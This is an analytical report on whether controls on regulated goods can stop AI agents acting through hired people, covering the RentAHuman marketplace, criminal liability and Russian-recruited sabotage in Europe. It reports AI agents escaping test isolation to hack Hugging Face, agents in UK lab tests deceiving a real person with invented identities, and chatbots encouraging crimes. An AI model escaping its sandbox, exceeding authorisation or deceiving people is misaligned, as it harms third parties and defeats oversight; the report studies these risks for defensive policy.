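# Can Controls on Medicines, Precursors and Hazardous Goods Stop AI Agents That Act Through People?

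## Diversion controls and AI agents that act through people

Diversion is the movement of a lawful product from its lawful use to a harmful or illegal one. For example, a cold medicine may go to a drug laboratory instead of a patient, or an industrial chemical may go into a bomb. A diversion control is a rule or practice meant to prevent this, such as a licence, an identity check, a sales record or a duty to report odd orders. Such controls are decades old. In *The governance of illicit synthetic drugs*, Cherney, O'Reilly and Grabosky (2005) trace the international system for drug-making chemicals mainly to a 1988 United Nations convention, which requires signatories to monitor who makes and distributes these chemicals.

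The people who designed these controls had human criminals in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a messaging service. It has no body, but it can hire, persuade or instruct a person to act for it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that fairly simple agents can already act in the physical world this way, without any advance in robotics. If so, an agent's harmful plan may still have to pass through a shop, a pharmacy or a customs post, and it matters whether anyone there can stop it.

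### Why guard the goods

Most work on AI safety focuses on the AI system itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitors around them. These safeguards sometimes fail, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that their effectiveness becomes uncertain when models interact with other models, tools and people. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one can hold if another fails. The report lists screening DNA orders and checking customers among the measures that could make biological and chemical attacks less likely. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise suggests the physical supply chain as a target for governance where people combine AI models with sensitive biological data.

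How much a second layer adds depends on how the layers fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this with the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which every layer has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. In symbols, let A be the failure of the model's safeguards and B the failure of the control on goods. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

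Suppose the AI safeguards and the control on goods each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But if whatever defeats the safeguards also defeats the control, both fail one time in ten, and the control adds no protection. To judge how much the control adds, we therefore need to know how often it fails when the safeguards have already failed.

There is some reason to hope that this number is low. A pharmacist's identity check is independent of the model, and a user who bypasses a model's restrictions does not change the law on who may buy a product. But this reasoning is not a measurement, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well any resilience measures work against risks from AI. The closest available evidence is the older record of controls on medicines, precursors and hazardous goods.

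### Where the harm begins

It helps to be precise about what an agent consists of. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write it as a configured system

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where M is the model, H is the harness (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, credentials and permissions), E is the environment, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. They keep the people whom the system affects separate from U, since those people may bear the consequences without having asked for anything. On this scheme reach is a matter of permissions as much as intelligence: a strong model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. The scheme also shows where diversion controls belong. Training and filters work on M and H. The threat of prosecution works on U. A seller who refuses an order belongs to E, and so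 does the person who came to collect it.

Harm can enter this system in three ways. A person may misuse an agent by giving it a harmful goal. An agent with an honest user may exceed its instructions. Or a third party may manipulate the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that it reads (prompt injection). Krook distinguishes the same three origins. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, classify harm only by whether the operator who deployed the agent sought it, so they count harm as unintentional both when an agent exceeds its instructions and when a third party manipulates it. That grouping is sensible for assigning blame, but it hides a difference that matters for prevention, because a third party who manipulates an agent does intend the result.

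In the clearest recent example of an agent exceeding its instructions, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue" and said the system did what its testers had asked, but cheated to do it. The incident is good evidence that an agent can cause harm that nobody requested, but it involved neither goods nor intermediaries, so it is not evidence that an agent has obtained dangerous goods without being asked.

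The three origins look alike to a seller, because each produces the same order for the same product. If the seller asks the account holder "did you mean to order this?", an honest operator may cancel the order at once, but a malicious one will say yes. Controls that bring a purchase to the account holder's attention should therefore work better against agents that have strayed or fallen under someone else's influence than against deliberate misuse, where the check has to succeed without the account holder's help.

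### The people in between

An intermediary is a person who carries out a physical act requested by another person or an AI agent. Some do it for money. Krook points to ordinary labour platforms and to RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), workers on RentAHuman cannot tell whether a person or a program is hiring them.

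Others may act because a system has persuaded them. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports on a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion and sent him to intercept a truck near Miami's airport that never came. The son killed himself some days later. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told the man it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. These are allegations, and a chatbot in conversation differs considerably from an agent executing a plan. If they are true, however, Gemini got a person to act without paying him.

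Money and persuasion explain why a person acts, but what the person knows may matter more for diversion controls. An unwitting intermediary does not know what purpose the act serves. Police have long encountered such people in money laundering. IC3's *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, sorts people who move stolen money into the unwitting, who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner; the witting, who ignore warning signs; and the complicit, who know their role. According to the notice, witting mules generally start out unwitting, so what a person knows can change during a scheme.

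In English law, as Krook explains it, a person who unknowingly performs a criminal act is an "innocent agent", and the law treats whoever got them to do it as the perpetrator. A worker who suspects something and decides not to ask may lose this protection. The doctrine works well when a guilty human is behind the act. When an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, there may be no guilty human, because the user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the AI agent is not a legal person. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", an existing term, and proposes to close it with new offences and strict liability for users, workers and developers.

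Even with such reforms, punishment can only deter people who know, or could find out, what they are part of. A control on goods can also stop people who have no way of knowing, because a seller can withhold a product from someone who has done nothing wrong and means no harm. This makes such controls attractive against AI agents that act through people, but it also means they burden innocent buyers.

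### Which goods, and at which step

A precursor is a substance with lawful uses that can also be made into a drug, an explosive or another harmful product. Authorities cannot simply ban precursors, because factories, farms and households need them. Cherney and colleagues describe an alternative in which authorities look for the "access points" where lawful trade meets illegal production, and concentrate there on the inputs they can most easily make scarce. When this works, illegal producers have to spend more money and effort, and take more risk, to get the same result.

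In this report, a chokepoint is a step that a harmful plan must pass through and that few enough parties control for someone to guard it. Guarding a product achieves little if a planner can do without it, and requires thousands of attentive shopkeepers if thousands of shops stock it. The US National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an expert committee's study of explosives precursors, found the problem of replaceable products in Northern Ireland, where controls on individual chemicals left the Provisional IRA able to change its tactics and do as much damage as before. The committee proposed controlling a range of chemicals together and revising the list as the threat changes.

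### Five things a control can do

The simplest control restricts who may buy. The law can ban sales to some groups, require a licence, or do something in between. In the National Academies' outline, a licence could involve a background check and proof of need. A ban requires no judgement of individual customers, only the assumption that permitted buyers are safer than excluded ones. A licence requires a stronger assumption, that the goods will be used for the licence holder's purpose.

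Customer verification means checking who a buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate need. An honest courier can pass the identity check with a real identity card, but all he knows about the need is what the person or program behind the request has told him. Unless the seller asks for evidence beyond the buyer's word, the check on need therefore assumes that the buyer knows what the goods are for.

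A control can also limit and record sales. In the registry that the National Academies describe, the buyer signs and shows a government identity document. The limit caps what one customer can obtain, and the record gives investigators a name, which is assumed to lead to somebody useful. That person may be only an intermediary who understood nothing, but is still a witness and often has the messages and payment details. IC3 asks people who suspect they have become mules to keep this material and give it to the police. Of all the functions of controls, this one may lose the least effectiveness when the buyer is innocent, though it often helps only after the goods have left the shop.

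Sellers can file suspicious-order reports, which notify the authorities that an order looks unusual. Cherney and colleagues found that the Netherlands had made these reports mandatory, while Britain relied on voluntary codes of conduct with industry, which they judged effective at securing cooperation. Reporting depends on harmful intent leaving a visible trace, either in the order (an odd quantity, a customer with no plausible use for the product) or in the buyer's manner. Manner is the weaker clue if the buyer doesn't know about the harmful purpose, and online sellers can't observe it at all. The National Academies saw the lack of direct contact as a main problem of internet sales. They urged governments and industry to concentrate on retail sales, especially e-commerce, and suggested that online sellers could require a verifiable licence or identity number before checkout.

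Lastly, officials and carriers can inspect goods in transit. Under the 1988 convention, an importing country may ask for notice before listed chemicals leave the exporting country. The notice names the exporter and importer and gives the expected date of dispatch, and the authorities at either end can then refuse the shipment. Customs services also enlist shipping firms, train their staff and assess their security. Officers can inspect goods without judging what the buyer knows or intends, but they need to know which consignments to check. Inspection in transit does little when someone buys a product in a local shop.

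The functions differ in how much they depend on what the buyer knows. Bans, quantity limits and inspections apply to the product itself. Checks on need, and reports based on a customer's behaviour, depend on signs of the buyer's purpose, and an unwitting intermediary does not know the real purpose. Agents that work through such people would therefore probably weaken these checks and reports much more than the product controls. This prediction is based on how the controls work, and the cases may show that it is wrong.

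### How to tell whether a control worked

Much of the literature does not measure whether controls reduced harm. Agencies count seizures, reports and inspections because those are what they can count. The National Academies cite preliminary evidence that European retail controls reduced the supply of precursors on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents. Both effects could plausibly lead to fewer attacks, but this evidence does not show whether attacks fell.

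If harm did fall, we need to know how much lower it was than it would have been without the law, and for how long. A drop that follows a new law may be part of a trend that began earlier, and even if the law caused it, it may last only until producers find another source.

Displacement is the shift to other goods, suppliers or places after a control takes effect. Any added harm from the replacements has to be subtracted from the reduction in harm from the controlled product. If deaths from a controlled product fall by sixty a year and deaths from its replacements rise by forty, the control has prevented twenty deaths a year. The National Academies note that even a complete end to homemade bombs would leave attackers with knives, firearms and vehicles.

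These controls cost lawful users money, delay their orders, reduce their privacy and sometimes leave them unable to get products they once could. The burden depends partly on a check's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless orders that it flags. Cherney and colleagues noted the burden on chemical manufacturers and retail pharmacists, and the National Academies reported that industry and users in Europe had suffered some adverse effects. Anyone who ignores these burdens when judging the controls will always favour the strictest rule.

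There is less evidence on whether diversion controls work than their age would suggest. Cherney and colleagues found in 2005 that few of the programmes they examined had been formally evaluated, and that nobody had assessed the overall effectiveness of Australia's programmes. Research on drug precursors has since grown enough for Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray to update and widen an earlier systematic review. For some of the worst harms, however, evaluators cannot compare rates before and after a control is introduced, because the harm has never happened or is too rare. They must instead use test orders to estimate a check's sensitivity, the share of truly dangerous orders that it flags, and infer its effect on harm from that.

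Diversion controls can be useful without being perfect. The National Academies expected controls on precursors to make access less likely, and said that they could not stop every malicious actor. A rule that halves a harm for several years, with a burden that lawful users can bear, has worked well even if a determined planner still gets through. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage one such planner can do.

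## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website on which AI agents can hire people for errands in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. An operator connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them, or post a task, called a "bounty", and wait for applications. The worker uploads proof of the job, usually a photograph, and the platform then releases the payment from escrow.

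Most of the jobs are small and some are odd. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, mentions checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks thirsty. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the start-up investor's profile of the company, lists recording household chores to train robots, photographing the inside of shops and picking up supplies. Fetching goods is therefore an advertised use of the site, although the profile doesn't mention regulated goods.

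### Many profiles, few jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers two weeks after its launch, about 590,000 in March and 776,000 in July. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles on 3 December. These are all the company's own counts. If they measure the same thing, about two thirds of the current workers joined in the first two weeks, and very few have joined since July.

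Signing up is free, but work is scarce. In March, Becher reported 11,300 open tasks for the 590,000 workers, and Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500. Even if every job had gone to a different person, only about one worker in a hundred would have had one. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs himself and had still earned nothing after two days.

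Jobs are scarce and many people compete for each one, so the number of profiles is a poor measure of how much agents do through people. It is a better guide to how easily an agent could find somebody.

### What the postings asked for

The best evidence about the site's clients comes from its first three weeks. Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings on 20 February 2026 and analysed them in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. All were from 5 February or later. The homepage then claimed 12,049 bounties. A single posting can seek hundreds of people, and the 303 postings had exactly 12,049 places for workers, so Mehta and Deshkumar infer that the homepage was counting places. If they are right, the 11,300 open tasks in March may also have been places, and the number of separate postings much smaller.

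Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through programmatic channels, which let software use the site without anyone clicking through it. Those 99 comprise 52 sent through the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects AI models to outside tools. The site's server labels each posting by channel, so clients cannot simply pick a label.

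Two coders independently judged whether each posting was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. To express how far the coders agreed, the study uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of postings on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Mehta and Deshkumar report 0.86 for the judgement of relevance and 0.81 for the classes. The 0.86 is hard to reconcile with their statement that the coders disagreed about 24 postings. That many disagreements puts $p_o$ at about 0.92. If roughly a sixth of the postings are relevant, $p_e$ is about 0.7 and kappa is somewhere above 0.7, which is still respectable agreement.

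| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another person in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account for pay |
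| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price of $25 per worker covers all the postings, including harmless ones, except for two joke postings priced at around a million dollars. The study's summary presents it as the median for these abuses, but most of them were priced lower.

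None of the six classes covers violence or the purchase of restricted goods. The posting closest to a physical threat asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. More than nine in ten tasks allowed remote work, so few required anyone to be physically present, even though the site was built to let AI agents act in the physical world through people.

Some of the labels are also questionable. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings came from one automated system that asked people to phone an institution and report back. Another posting that the coders marked as relevant came from an agent called Clawdia, which asked for someone to bring a cold drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar present it as a complete path from software to the physical world. Krook quotes more of what is evidently the same posting,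 in which the man is the agent's own user and wanted a Pepsi. The posting is a good example of an agent hiring someone to carry out its user's request, but it is hard to see how it is abusive.

Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace for human clients, involved abuse such as creating accounts. On RentAHuman, the six classes add up to 35 postings, or 12 per cent, though Mehta and Deshkumar elsewhere count 51 abusive postings, or 17 per cent, and do not explain the difference. These figures give no sign that a marketplace for agents attracts more abuse than one for people, but definitions of abuse vary, and the sample is small and comes from the launch period. A bigger gap in the evidence is the private messages between clients and workers, which outsiders cannot see.

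### Who was hiring

A programmatic posting does not prove that an autonomous agent was behind it, because a person can write a script that posts many tasks, or use an agent and approve its every step. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other accounts reused nearly identical titles, and one system requested results at an address that only a program on the client's computer could read. Software probably did the posting, but these signs do not show who chose the goal.

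The study's threat model lists a malicious human who uses automation as "observed", but an agent that departs from its operator's wishes as only "partially observed". Mehta and Deshkumar saw no case of an agent hijacked through prompt injection. According to Becher, Rogers found that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their AI start-ups.

Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 postings a lower bound because a program that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. They are right about automated postings, but the number made by autonomous agents could be well below 99 if people directed most of the software.

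Workers had even less information. Each posting had a field for client type, which read "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones. Clients could change their display names, and one account used three. The task description gave the immediate instruction but not the reason for it. Mehta and Deshkumar want the platform to label clients accurately, show which channel a posting came through and warn workers about risky kinds of task. With accurate labels, workers would know when software was hiring them, but they would still not know the purpose of the task.

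Dubiously worded postings still drew many applications. The median posting drew 29, but one of the postings for bulk email accounts drew 87, the request for help with login codes drew 79, and one posting connected with the impersonation scheme drew 72. The counts do not show how many applicants understood what they were applying for.

It is also unclear how much of this work people did. Clients filled between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the places, depending on which of the study's figures one uses, and 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed list no hired worker. But one of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client neither accepted the application nor paid. Clients can evidently get some work from applicants they do not hire, so the number of hires may understate the number of tasks people carried out.

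### Screening the postings

Mehta and Deshkumar then asked whether simple checks would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules. Six flag content about creating accounts, sharing passwords, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, contact outside the platform, and paid following. The seventh flags postings that offer many places at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, including every one that the coders had labelled as abusive. Only one of the 52 was harmless, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent of all harmless postings.

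These results are too good to expect in practice. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the coders had finished, and argue that this prevented circularity. It did keep the rules from shaping most of the labels, though the coders confirmed two borderline postings as abusive only after the rules had caught them. More seriously, the researchers tested the rules on the same postings they had studied when writing them. A fair test would use postings from a later month. They also didn't count obvious test posts and spam as false alarms when the rules flagged them. They accept that a careful client could get around simple rules, and propose adding trained classifiers, limits on how fast an account can post, and human approval for high-risk tasks.

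Even so, the exercise shows that simple screening would have removed the crudest fraud, and the researchers saw no sign that the platform was doing any. None of the seven rules covers purchases, which is unsurprising, since the sample contained no abuse involving them. Other marketplaces have policies that address dangerous goods more directly. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bans illegal goods and the construction of weapons. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* bans tasks that facilitate illegal weapons trafficking or help anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. According to the policy, software checks every posting for compliance. These documents show that a marketplace can adopt such a check, but neither gives results, so it is unclear how well the check works.

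It is unclear what safeguards RentAHuman itself has added since February. In December its homepage advertised verified profiles, review of the worker's proof and payment through escrow, which mainly protect clients and workers from each other. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's notes for developers, adds that administrators review payment disputes and that some functions require verification. The platform also filters workers by country. When the JURIST commentator registered from Iran, it told him that bounties were not available there. Neither the homepage nor the developer notes mention screening what clients ask for. The company may screen postings without advertising it, but these sources give no evidence that it has adopted the checks that Mehta and Deshkumar proposed.

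Operators can add their own safeguard. ClawHub's *Security audit* of an add-on that lets agents use RentAHuman recommends that a human give final approval to every posting, message, hire and payment. Like a seller's query to the account holder, this helps only if the operator is honest.

The marketplace would probably be only a weak chokepoint. Krook points out that agents can also hire through general platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, and Mehta and Deshkumar cite research in which anonymous online markets reliably reappeared after the authorities closed them. Strict screening on one site would protect that site's workers but might push harmful requests to another. But a person hired to buy a regulated product has to go to a seller, whichever platform recruited them.

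### Responsibility when the worker is innocent

Under the doctrine of the innocent agent, which is much older than the internet, a person who knowingly uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is responsible for it. Krook illustrates this with the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder even though his wife had handed over the apple, and she was not guilty because she did not know it was poisoned.

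When the next party up the chain is an AI agent, there may be no such person, which creates a responsibility gap. To see how often this would happen, Krook examines five scenarios: an agent that exceeds its instructions, a criminal user, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and several agents working together. For each scenario, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the twenty answers, he counts one clear yes (the criminal user), ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party escapes liability.

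This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the negative answers, one for each scenario, are for the AI agent, which no court can convict. Justice also does not require all four parties to be guilty, and one responsible person may be enough. The gap is clearest where an agent has exceeded its instructions and the worker knew nothing. In practice, there is also a gap when nobody can identify the user. Krook observes that the worker may then be the only person the police can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold him responsible. Payment records might help police trace the user, since the JURIST commentator found that the site takes ordinary cards and bank transfers, although Becher also lists cryptocurrency.

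The JURIST commentary identifies the same gap in contract law. An unpaid worker might sue the agent's developer, the account holder or RentAHuman itself. The site describes agents as "hiring" people, but that does not settle which of the three the worker should sue.

Krook proposes reforms for each of the humans involved. Users would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. He compares them to keepers of dangerous animals, who can be liable under the Animals Act 1971 for harm an animal does even if they were not careless. Users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards would commit a new offence. For developers, he borrows the Australian doctrine of "systems intentionality", which lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company that released an agent without serious testing might then count as reckless.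 Developers would also be strictly liable for large-scale harm to society, much as chemical manufacturers are for pollution.

He rejects punishing the AI agent. If a court banned one agent, its user could open a new account and start another, and banning the whole model would also ban every harmless copy of it. He has more sympathy for schemes that tie each agent to an identified human, or to a legal entity with assets a court could seize, but thinks they still leave gaps.

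Krook raises several objections to his own proposals. The comparison with animals works only if the user knew the agent was dangerous, but an agent may misbehave with no history of doing so. Making it an offence to bypass safeguards could criminalise researchers who do so to find weaknesses. Strict liability might punish developers for bypasses they cannot yet fully prevent, despite years of work. He also doubts the common suggestion that a human should approve everything an agent does, because agents make too many decisions and supervisors tend to rely too much on the systems they supervise.

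His treatment of workers is the least convincing part. In the body of the paper, he expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care, under which workers should make enquiries before doing something suspicious for an agent. In the conclusion, he proposes strict liability for workers as well, at least for commonly known risks. That would make liable the people whom the innocent-agent doctrine protects, and it cannot deter someone who has no sign that anything is wrong. A duty of care is more sensible because it gives workers a reason to refuse errands that look wrong, without making liable those whose errands looked ordinary.

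### What AI systems have got people to do

An AI system can also influence someone without hiring them. Krook's main example is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was sentenced in 2023. Chail, a young man with a mental illness, had long conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. In December 2021 he told it that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted himself, it assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

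Krook argues that a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts have held that even a few approving words can be enough. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it.

The Chail case is strong evidence that a chatbot can encourage a crime, but weak evidence about agents that recruit, because Chail brought the plan to the conversation himself and nobody paid him. Unlike an unwitting intermediary, he knew what he meant to do, so a seller who asked a buyer like him about his purpose would be asking someone who knew it. The lawsuit over Google's Gemini alleges that the chatbot supplied the mission as well as the encouragement, but a court has yet to test that claim.

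A British test offers better evidence that an agent may try to use an unsuspecting person on its own initiative. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into approving it. No real-world harm resulted. The agent used deception instead of money, and the act it wanted was digital, but it did try, without the testers' authorisation, to make a person carry out a step whose purpose it had hidden.

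None of these cases involves a physical injury that an AI agent arranged through a hired person. Krook, who collects real incidents to support his scenarios, describes no such injury, and neither do Mehta and Deshkumar, Becher or the JURIST commentator. But none of them set out to search for injuries, so this is only weak evidence that there have been none. Such a case could also be hard to recognise, because a worker who believed that a person had hired him would tell the police so. Unless the police traced the account, they might look for a human recruiter like the ones that states already use to hire strangers online.

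## Sabotage in Europe by people recruited online

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have blamed Russian intelligence services for fires, vandalism and attempted bombings carried out by hired civilians. Russia denies involvement. An organiser typically contacts someone through a messaging app such as Telegram, offers money for a task, and gives a false reason for it or none at all. This is the nearest real precedent for an AI agent that acts through strangers in a country where it has no presence, but because people run the campaign, it doesn't show what AI agents can do.

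Russia's reliance on strangers may itself be a result of displacement. Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, cites the risk firm Dragonfly's finding that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Dragonfly says Moscow outsourced the work because European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers who worked under diplomatic cover.

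### Counting the incidents

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, keeps a list of incidents with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. Poland had the most (31), followed by France (20), Germany and Lithuania (15 each), and the United Kingdom (12). An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports more than 150 by May. Both counts depend on officials publicly blaming Russia, so neither strongly confirms the other.

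Researchers agree that incidents rose steeply in 2024. Jones (2025), in *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West*, found that attacks nearly tripled from 2023, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found that they almost quadrupled. The trend in early 2025 is much less clear. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), Jones counted only four completed or attempted acts of sabotage in the first half of that year, but the IISS recorded 55 incidents of a broader kind between November 2024 and March 2025. Some of the apparent fall may also reflect late discovery, since ICCT added eight previously missed incidents from early 2025 when it updated its list in February 2026.

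The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports the latest IISS figures, which cover the year to September 2026. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from 4 to 11. Arson made up 16 per cent of all recorded incidents and explosives 12 per cent, which implies a total of about 90, compared with about 100 the year before by the same calculation. Sabotage rose by 16 per cent over the same period, so the total must include activity other than sabotage. The fall in the total fits the IISS's finding that Russian intelligence activity as a whole declined.

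All these counts probably miss many cases. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT notes that they rarely identify the perpetrators. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia.

### Who the recruits were and what they knew

ICCT identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 per cent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all acted for money. Forty-four had criminal records, and 25 were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18. The largest group had roots in former Soviet states, most commonly Ukraine, and many of them were refugees who were unemployed or in debt. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, usually for a few hundred euros, and left straight afterwards. Recruiters often began with small, simple tasks and gradually moved to more serious ones for higher pay.

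About nine in ten recruits acted with at least one other person, and friends played a crucial part in recruiting young people. Remote organisers therefore relied heavily on trust between people who already knew each other.

The number of recruits who knew whom they were working for is harder to establish. ICCT classes 26 of the 172 as pro-Kremlin believers, all but one of whom knew. It gives no figure for the others, but describes young recruits as often unaware of the real client. Organisers also lied to some recruits. After one arson attempt failed, the organisers offered a reward in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the targeted house. According to the IISS, some couriers may not know what is in the packages they carry.

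An arsonist who believes such a lie and a courier with a sealed package are both unwitting intermediaries, because neither knows the purpose of the act. But the arsonist knows that he is committing a crime and has something to hide from a seller or a police officer, while the courier is an honest customer and may behave exactly like one. Checks that look for suspicious behaviour may therefore work even on unwitting intermediaries, as long as the act is obviously criminal.

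### The Leyton arson

On the night of 20 March 2024, a fire damaged two warehouse units on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. The businesses there delivered goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and satellite equipment. Sixty firefighters attended, and residents of flats next to the site left their homes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage cost about £1.3 million. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) set out who ordered the fire and what each participant knew.

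The order came from the Wagner Group, a Russian military company that Britain had banned as a terrorist organisation and the Russian state had brought under its direct control. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had joined a Wagner channel on Telegram in June 2023 and was in contact with two anonymous accounts. The group below Earl came together within a day. On the day of the fire, he offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver through his mother.

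| Defendant | Part in the case | Knew beforehand that the fire was for Russia? | Total sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Took the order and directed the fire remotely | Yes | 23 years, 6 of them on licence |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | No | 13 years, 1 on licence |
| Mensah | Assembled the group and went to the scene | No | 10 years, 1 on licence |
| Rose | Set the fire | No | 9 years 10 months, 1 year on licence |
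| Asmena | Went with the group and found the driver | No | 8 years, 1 on licence |
| Evans | Knew of the plans and did not tell the police | Yes | 10 years, 1 on licence |

Time on licence is time under supervision outside prison. Some of the totals include other crimes, such as drug dealing by Earl and his customer Ashton Evans, in Wales. Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty. They were the first people prosecuted under the National Security Act 2023, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. A jury convicted Mensah, Rose and Asmena of arson that recklessly endangered life, but acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. The driver may be the case's clearest example of an innocent intermediary.

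The prosecution accepted that Reeves and the three men at the scene learned the purpose only afterwards. Someone online had told Reeves that the target was a "bad person". The judge still treated the terrorist connection as making their crime more serious, but gave it less weight because they had not known about it.

The court record also casts doubt on part of ICCT's classification. ICCT gives "the group led by Dylan Earl" as an example of believers who knowingly worked for Russia. The judge found that Earl's main motive was greed and that his political enthusiasm may have been role play, and four of the five people convicted of the arson did not know at the time that Russia was involved. Her findings deserve more weight than ICCT's classification because they rest on trial evidence. If ICCT counted the whole group as believers, its figure of 26 is too high.

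After the fire, Earl and Reeves began planning attacks on the London businesses of a Russian dissident, whom they also discussed kidnapping. Reeves, who now knew about Wagner, approached Mensah again. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week. Nobody in Russia stood trial, and the judge said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

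### When ordinary goods are enough

The Leyton fire required nothing that sellers may supply only to licensed or vetted buyers. Arson in general needs only everyday goods, so diversion controls have no restricted purchase to stop. Other tasks on ICCT's list, such as photographing infrastructure, hanging posters and spraying graffiti, need even less. This is the main limit of controlling goods as a defence against anyone who acts through other people, whether an intelligence officer or an AI agent.

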